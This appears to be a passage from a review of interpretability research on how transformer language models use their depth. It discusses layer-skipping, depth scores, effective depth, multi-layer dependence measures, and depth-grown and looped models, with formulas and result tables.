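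Other measurements changed at about the same depth, around the middle of the model. Each layer's output became much smaller relative to the stream, except in the last few layers. Outputs before that point often pointed against the stream, partly erasing it, while later outputs tended to strengthen what was already there. The logit lens's predictions also began to approach the model's final prediction. Csordás and colleagues infer that the second half of the model refines a prediction using information the first half has gathered.

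They did find some composition in another test, where they removed one layer's output from the input of a single later layer and left the rest of the model unchanged. This had a strong effect for a few pairs of layers, including some that were far apart and some that passed information between tokens, as induction heads do. The disagreement is therefore about how common composition is and where in the model it happens.

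### Effects on later tokens

Csordás and colleagues also skipped a layer only up to a certain token and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had almost no effect on later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. This suggests that the second half does not produce intermediate results for later tokens to reuse.

The architecture makes part of this result likely, because later tokens can use layer 10's output through attention in any of the next 70 layers, but layer 70's output only in the last ten. The test also misses composition within a single token. If layer 50 computes "Texas" at the end of a question and layer 60 uses it to compute "Austin", the second half of the model has composed two steps, even if no later token uses either result.

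### Harder problems and the depth score

If a model does later steps in later layers, questions with more steps should rely more on those layers. To test this, Csordás and colleagues calculated a depth score. Let $e_l$ be the average effect of skipping layer $l$ on later layers at later tokens. The score is the average layer number, weighted by these effects:

$$D = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

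In a three-layer model with effects of 3, 2 and 1, the score is 10/6, or about 1.7. If the effects are 1, 2 and 3, it is about 2.3.

The researchers used 20 multi-hop questions for each number of hops and 20 competition maths problems for each difficulty level. The score did not rise with the number of hops or the difficulty in the Llama 3.1 or Qwen 3 models they tested.

With 20 examples per level, the test could miss a small increase. The score also depends only on how the effects are distributed, so doubling all three effects in the example would not change it. A more serious problem is that the researchers split earlier tokens from later ones at points within the answer. The model computes the first word of the answer before any of these points, so the late layers that produce it affect the score only if the model uses their output to compute later words. If the answer is short, the score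 could largely miss the second hop.

In a further test on individual problems, the researchers replaced the residual stream at one token and layer at a time with an average vector that contained no information specific to the problem, then checked whether the answer changed. In an arithmetic problem, every token mattered until about the middle of Llama 3.1 8B, and the numbers used in later steps did not matter for longer than those used in earlier ones. The researchers took this as a sign that "no composition is happening".

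That conclusion is too strong. The result is evidence against models doing one arithmetic operation after another in successive layers. But a model could combine inputs in pairs, as in the shortcuts described in the section on tasks that need layers in sequence. It would then use all the inputs early and still compose over several layers. Even half of an 80-layer model has 40 layers for this composition.

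Unlike in the other models, the early layers of Qwen 3 32B seemed to work independently of each other's results at previous tokens until about layer 40, where a single layer used many of their results at once. So the boundary between layers that build on each other and more independent layers is not always halfway through the model, and the more independent layers can come first.

### Mapping a small model onto a larger one

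A deeper model might use its extra layers to do new computations or to do the same ones in smaller steps. Csordás and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, with Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. They trained 1,344 linear maps, one for each pair of layers, to predict the larger model's residual stream from the smaller model's.

Layers at the same relative depth matched best. For example, a layer halfway through the small model was most useful for predicting a layer about halfway through the large one. The researchers conclude that the larger model spreads similar computations over more layers.

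This is evidence that the two models process text in a similar order, but it does not rule out new computations in the larger one. The best match can still be incomplete, and the error is measured relative to the whole vector. If a new intermediate result accounts for 5% of the vector's length, a map that misses it completely may have an error of only about 5%. The study also tested only one pair of models.

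Deeper models tend to perform better. Csordás and colleagues found that depth predicted benchmark performance across 132 open base models, even after they controlled for width. Extra layers can therefore be useful even if they mainly refine predictions.

### Effective depth across model sizes

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, applied similar tests to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They defined effective depth as the point where a model moves from computing features to refining its prediction, and located it in three ways, one for each column of percentages below. The first column shows where layer outputs stop opposing the residual stream and start strengthening it. The second shows where the KL divergence between the logit lens prediction and the final prediction falls below half its maximum. The third shows where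 the five most likely tokens first overlap with the final five by more than 30%. All figures are for the instruction-tuned models on GSM8K.

| Model | Layers | Outputs strengthen the stream | Divergence halves | Top tokens overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 75% | 82% | 86% |
| 7B | 28 | 75% | 93% | 96% |
| 14B | 48 | 69% | 88% | 96% |
| 32B | 64 | 73% | 92% | 95% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that effective depth stays a roughly constant share of total depth as models grow. Effective depth also did not increase consistently from everyday language questions to grade-school and competition maths, or in models trained to write long chains of reasoning. They suggest that the reasoning models improve by writing more text rather than by computing more deeply for each token.

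The first measure supports the conclusion about size better than the other two, which rise somewhat between the smallest model and the larger ones. The share of layers left for refinement also depends on the measure. In the 32B model, it is about a quarter by the first measure and 5% by the last. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. For one 1.5B reasoning model, effective depth by the divergence measure was 7% on GSM8K but 89% on competition maths.

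Hu and colleagues repeated the layer-skipping test to check whether one layer uses another's output, which none of the three measures tests. They again found that layers in the second half of the model had less influence on later layers at every model size.

### Family relations with one-word answers

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* that earlier studies missed some adaptation because those studies defined difficulty loosely and averaged over many answer tokens. They tested pretrained models with up to 14 billion parameters on short family stories that end just before a one-token answer, such as "Ruth has a son called Ben. Ben has a sister called Ida. Therefore, Ida is Ruth's". The stories had 2 to 10 relations, with 100 stories for each number of relations.

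In several of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the logit lens showed correct answers a few layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference. Uncertainty, rather than additional steps, could explain part of the delay. The models were less accurate on long chains, and a correct answer that is only slightly more probable than the alternatives may take more layers to become the top prediction.

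Curth and colleagues also used activation patching to follow information through the stories. They changed one relation, such as "brother" to "father", and then restored the original vector at one token and layer. If restoring it at the changed word no longer brings back the original answer after layer 10, the information has already moved to other tokens. If restoring it at the last token works from layer 20 onwards, the last token's vector already contains all the information about that relation needed for the answer.

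In longer stories, information usually left the changed word in an earlier layer. On average it also reached the last token earlier, although this did not recur in stories with more varied relations. The models therefore seem to adapt to longer chains by starting to combine relations sooner, whereas a hop-by-hop account predicts that longer chains finish in later layers.

The effect was clearer after finetuning. Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, using either full finetuning, which changes all the weights, or LoRA, which trains only small additions to the attention weights. Both kinds of model learned to start combining information earlier and finish later for longer chains. Only the fully finetuned models produced readable answers later for harder stories.

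The fully finetuned models lost their general language ability and did worse on stories with 11 to 15 relations, which the LoRA models handled well. Curth and colleagues suggest that the fully finetuned models had already used all their layers on the training stories and had none left over. They also suggest that a general language model has to keep some layers for other work, such as combining word fragments.

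### Learning arithmetic from scratch

When Csordás and colleagues trained models with 244 million parameters on arithmetic alone, later steps of a calculation used deeper layers in all of them. The effect was stronger in MoEUT, a transformer that reuses weights across layers. It was also stronger when the models were not trained to predict the text of the question. Much of a question is unpredictable, so a model trained to predict it may use its late layers to adjust probabilities.

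This evidence comes from inspecting only four problems, but together with the results on family stories, it suggests that ordinary transformers can learn to use more layers for later steps. They often don't, which may be because of what they learn in pretraining.

Finetuning does not always change this. When Csordás and colleagues finetuned Llama 3.2 3B on the same arithmetic, late layers became more important only for the last one or two tokens before the answer. Their learning rate was a tenth of the one Curth and colleagues used, so the training may have changed the model too little. The two studies also used different models and tasks.

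### Dependence among three layers

Kim and Lim extended their measure of dependence to groups of up to six neighbouring layers. For three layers, the aim is to isolate an effect that appears only when all three run. Let $F^S$ be the stream after running only the layers in $S$, in their usual order, starting from $h$. The three-layer term subtracts what each pair produces, adds back the single-layer effects that this removes too often, and then subtracts the starting stream:

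$$U_{123} = F^{123} - F^{12} - F^{13} - F^{23} + F^{1} + F^{2} + F^{3} - F^{\emptyset}$$

The formula becomes simpler if the runs are grouped into pairs that differ only in layer 3. For example, $F^{123} - F^{12}$ is what layer 3 writes after layers 1 and 2 have run, or $g_3(F^{12})$. Doing the same for the other pairs gives:

$$U_{123} = g_3(F^{12}) - g_3(F^{1}) - g_3(F^{2}) + g_3(h)$$

The terms can also be arranged like this:

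$$U_{123} = \left[g_3(F^{12}) - g_3(F^{2})\right] - \left[g_3(F^{1}) - g_3(h)\right]$$

The first bracket is layer 1's effect on layer 3 when layer 2 runs, and the second is the same effect when layer 2 does not run. The term is zero if layer 2 does not change this effect. As with pairs, Kim and Lim divide the term's length by the length of what the last layer writes in the full run.

The table gives the average scaled values for four of the seven models, before and after training. For OLMo and Amber, the "before" values come from the earliest released version, which was already partly trained.

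| Model | Two layers | Three layers | Six layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.35 → 0.62 | 0.14 → 0.54 | 0.02 → 0.98 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.30 → 0.54 | 0.11 → 0.54 | 0.02 → 1.40 |
| OLMo-1B | 0.39 → 0.80 | 0.19 → 0.74 | 0.07 → 1.08 |
| Amber-7B | 0.30 → 0.52 | 0.12 → 0.36 | 0.03 → 0.37 |

The two-layer values for OLMo and Amber started in the same range as those for the Pythia models, 0.30 to 0.43. After training, the range was wider, from 0.52 to 0.80. Values for larger groups of layers started much lower and increased by much larger factors. In Pythia-1.4B, the values stayed close to their starting level for roughly the first 2 billion training tokens and then rose.

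### Three ways to get the same score

A three-layer term can be large even when the computation doesn't need all three layers. Suppose the stream starts at $(0, 0)$, and layers 1 and 2 each add 1 to the second number. Layer 3 adds 10 to the first number if the second is above a threshold. With a threshold of 1.5, layer 3 needs both earlier layers, but with a threshold of 0.5, either one is enough.

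The third row of the table adds one more layer to the earlier refinement example, in which a guess starts at 4 and each layer moves it halfway to the correct value, 8.

| Case | $g_3(F^{12})$ | $g_3(F^{1})$ | $g_3(F^{2})$ | $g_3(h)$ | $U_{123}$ | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 needs both | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Either is enough | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −10 | 1 |
| Refinement by halves | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

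All three cases score 1 because scaling uses the length of the term and discards its sign. Refinement by halves scores 1 for any number of layers. The values Kim and Lim found in trained models could therefore come from composition, backup layers, large corrections to a shared guess, or a mixture of these. Linear layers and normalization can also produce nonzero terms, as they can for pairs.

The results make very gradual refinement an unlikely explanation for the average scores. If each layer closed only a tenth of the remaining gap, the score would be 0.11 for two layers and 0.01 for three. In the trained models, the three-layer scores were close to the two-layer scores, except in Amber, where they were somewhat lower.

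Such backup effects also occur among MLPs. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) examined early MLPs in GPT-2 small on a task where the model must predict a later year. Removing MLP1 lowered the logit difference by 0.37 and removing MLP2 lowered it by 0.52, but removing both lowered it by 1.11, more than the sum. If MLP2 had only passed on MLP1's result, removing both should have done less damage than the sum. The extra damage suggests that their functions overlap. Measuring interactions along the direction of the correct answer and keeping their sign could therefore help distinguish a chain from a backup.

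### Deleting the joint effect

Kim and Lim extended their deletion test from pairs of layers to groups of up to six in all seven models. Subtracting the joint effect did more damage than subtracting a random vector in all 35 comparisons.

Deleting the layers' joint effects consistently raised perplexity more than random subtractions of the same size did. This is good evidence that the joint effects matter more to the models' predictions than arbitrary changes of that size. The size of the difference varied greatly. For three layers in Pythia-6.9B, perplexity rose by a factor of 809 after deletion and by a factor of 2 after the random subtraction. For four layers in Amber-7B, the factors were 1.1 and 1.04.

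Harm to the prediction from deleting the joint effect is weaker evidence that the models need a composed computation. When layer 3 needs both earlier layers, the full run ends at $(10, 2)$, and deleting the joint effect gives $(0, 2)$, which removes layer 3's contribution. When either layer is enough, the joint effect is $(-10, 0)$, so deleting it gives $(20, 2)$. This doubles layer 3's contribution and could harm the prediction even though layer 3 needed only one of the earlier layers.

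Skipping layers also creates artificial states. In Pythia-410M, skipping layers 5 to 8 raised perplexity from 35 to almost 16,000, while skipping layers 18 to 21 raised it to 156. Calculating a joint effect for the early group requires running the last layer on the states these removals leave, so a large value may partly reflect how badly that layer handles inputs it never received in training. Resampling would keep the states closer to normal, but the resulting term would measure something slightly different.

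For two layers, deleting $d_{ij}$ from the normal result is equivalent to running both layers on the same input and adding their outputs to it, which gives $h + g_i(h) + g_j(h)$. *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs* (2025) tried this in pretrained models and found that long stretches of neighbouring layers could run in parallel pairs with only a minor increase in perplexity. Groups of three worked less well.

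This seems to conflict with Kim and Lim, who found that deleting $d_{ij}$ more than doubled perplexity in every model and raised it by a factor of 218 in OLMo-1B. The choice of layers could explain much of the difference. Kim and Lim report only an average for each model, which can depend heavily on a few sensitive pairs. If one pair out of 23 raises perplexity by a factor of 200 and the rest raise it by 5%, the average increase is almost tenfold. Separate results for each pair would show whether most layers in these models could also run in parallel.

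### Whether the findings conflict

The averages that Kim and Lim report are compatible with weak dependence in the second half of a model. For example, if pairs in the first half scored 0.9 and pairs in the second half scored 0.33, the geometric mean would be about 0.54, the average reported for Pythia-6.9B.

Their results by depth partly fit this explanation. For groups of four layers, dependence was strongest in about the first third of the layers in six of the seven models. But for pairs of layers, it was strongest near the end in five of the seven, and in Amber this was true for larger groups too. Csordás and colleagues also found exceptions in the last few layers of Llama, so both studies fit a pattern of strong dependence early on, weaker dependence later, and a few influential layers at the end, though not every model follows it.

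The studies also measure different connections. Kim and Lim mainly measure pairs of neighbouring layers, which make up 31 of the 496 possible pairs in a 32-layer model, so they could miss an attention head that reads what another head wrote ten layers earlier. Csordás and colleagues found strong effects between distant layers, but their clearest result on the second half of the layers concerns later tokens, which Kim and Lim do not measure separately.

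Researchers still disagree about how to interpret the evidence. When a model uses no extra depth on harder problems, Csordás and colleagues tend to conclude that it isn't composing, but a model can compose within a fixed number of layers. Kim and Lim correctly treat joint effects as evidence against independent refinement, but successive corrections to one guess also depend on each other. The best comparison would run both tests on the same model and text, report each pair of layers separately, and replace the content of an early result to see whether later layers respond to the change.

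### Growing and looping layers

If pretrained models underuse their later layers, the cause could be the architecture or the way they are trained. Depth-grown models help separate the two because they have the same architecture as models trained at full depth from the start. Their training starts with a shallow model and repeatedly copies layers from its middle into new layers, which then learn their own weights.

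Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, compared a standard model with depth-grown models at 1.7 billion parameters. On a task that requires following variable assignments, the standard model came close to its final accuracy by layer 18 of 24, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. The grown models also had higher depth scores. Because the architecture was the same, the training procedure must have caused the difference.

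The same study tested a common explanation for weak late layers. In standard transformers, the residual stream grows with depth, which makes it harder for later layers to change. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) links this growth to poorer use of layers in models with 12 to 32 layers. But in the 2025 comparison, LayerNorm Scaling, which is designed to limit this growth, gave a lower depth score than standard training. So limiting the growth may not be enough to make late layers more useful.

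Looped models, like the one in the section on multi-hop questions, change the architecture instead. *From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2026) compared them with grown and standard models. The reasoning tests in the table are short artificial tasks, such as copying words or finding the value of c after "a=3, b=8, c=a".

| Model | Distinct layers | Layers run | Loss on text | Reasoning tests | Maths word problems |
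|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24 | 24 | 1.96 | 34.6% | 13.6% |
| Grown | 24 | 24 | 1.96 | 48.0% | 18.2% |
| Standard | 12 | 12 | 2.01 | 35.4% | 5.4% |
| Looped in the middle | 12 | 24 | 2.05 | 39.9% | 6.9% |
| Standard | 4 | 4 | 2.29 | 16.6% | 2.2% |
| Fully looped | 4 | 24 | 2.12 | 33.8% | 3.4% |

The grown model did much better on reasoning than the standard 24-layer model, although both predicted text equally well. Looping also improved reasoning when the number of distinct layers was the same. But the looped models still did worse than the standard 24-layer model on maths word problems, so running more layers did not make up for having fewer distinct ones.

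The grown and looped models relied more on late layers than the standard model did. In the grown model and the one looped in the middle, every fourth layer depended directly on many earlier layers. Repeating a block of four middle layers after training also improved the grown models on some tasks, at most doubling their accuracy, but rarely helped the standard model. That a block can usefully process its own output suggests iterative refinement, which is how Kapl and colleagues describe the mechanism shared by grown and looped models. Greater use of late layers therefore doesn't have to mean a longer chain of different steps.

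*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that layers still divide up roles when a model runs them in a loop. The repeated blocks tended to go through stages like those in ordinary transformers. When a looped model did not settle into a stable pattern, the roles of its layers could drift from one repetition to the next.

The design of the residual stream also affects whether more layers help. In *DepthBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models with about 400 million parameters, making the deeper ones narrower. In the standard design, going from 16 to 32 layers raised the loss from 2.759 to 2.782. The loss fell from 2.729 to 2.699 with hyper-connections, which use several parallel residual streams, and from 2.751 to 2.718 in a design where each layer can select from the outputs of all earlier layers.

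At 1.6 billion parameters, only the design that gives layers direct access to earlier layers' outputs still improved clearly with depth. The residual connection is therefore a plausible reason, alongside the training procedure, that standard models use depth poorly. But a lower loss alone doesn't establish whether the extra layers pass intermediate results to each other. Cutting particular connections in the deep and shallow versions would test this directly.
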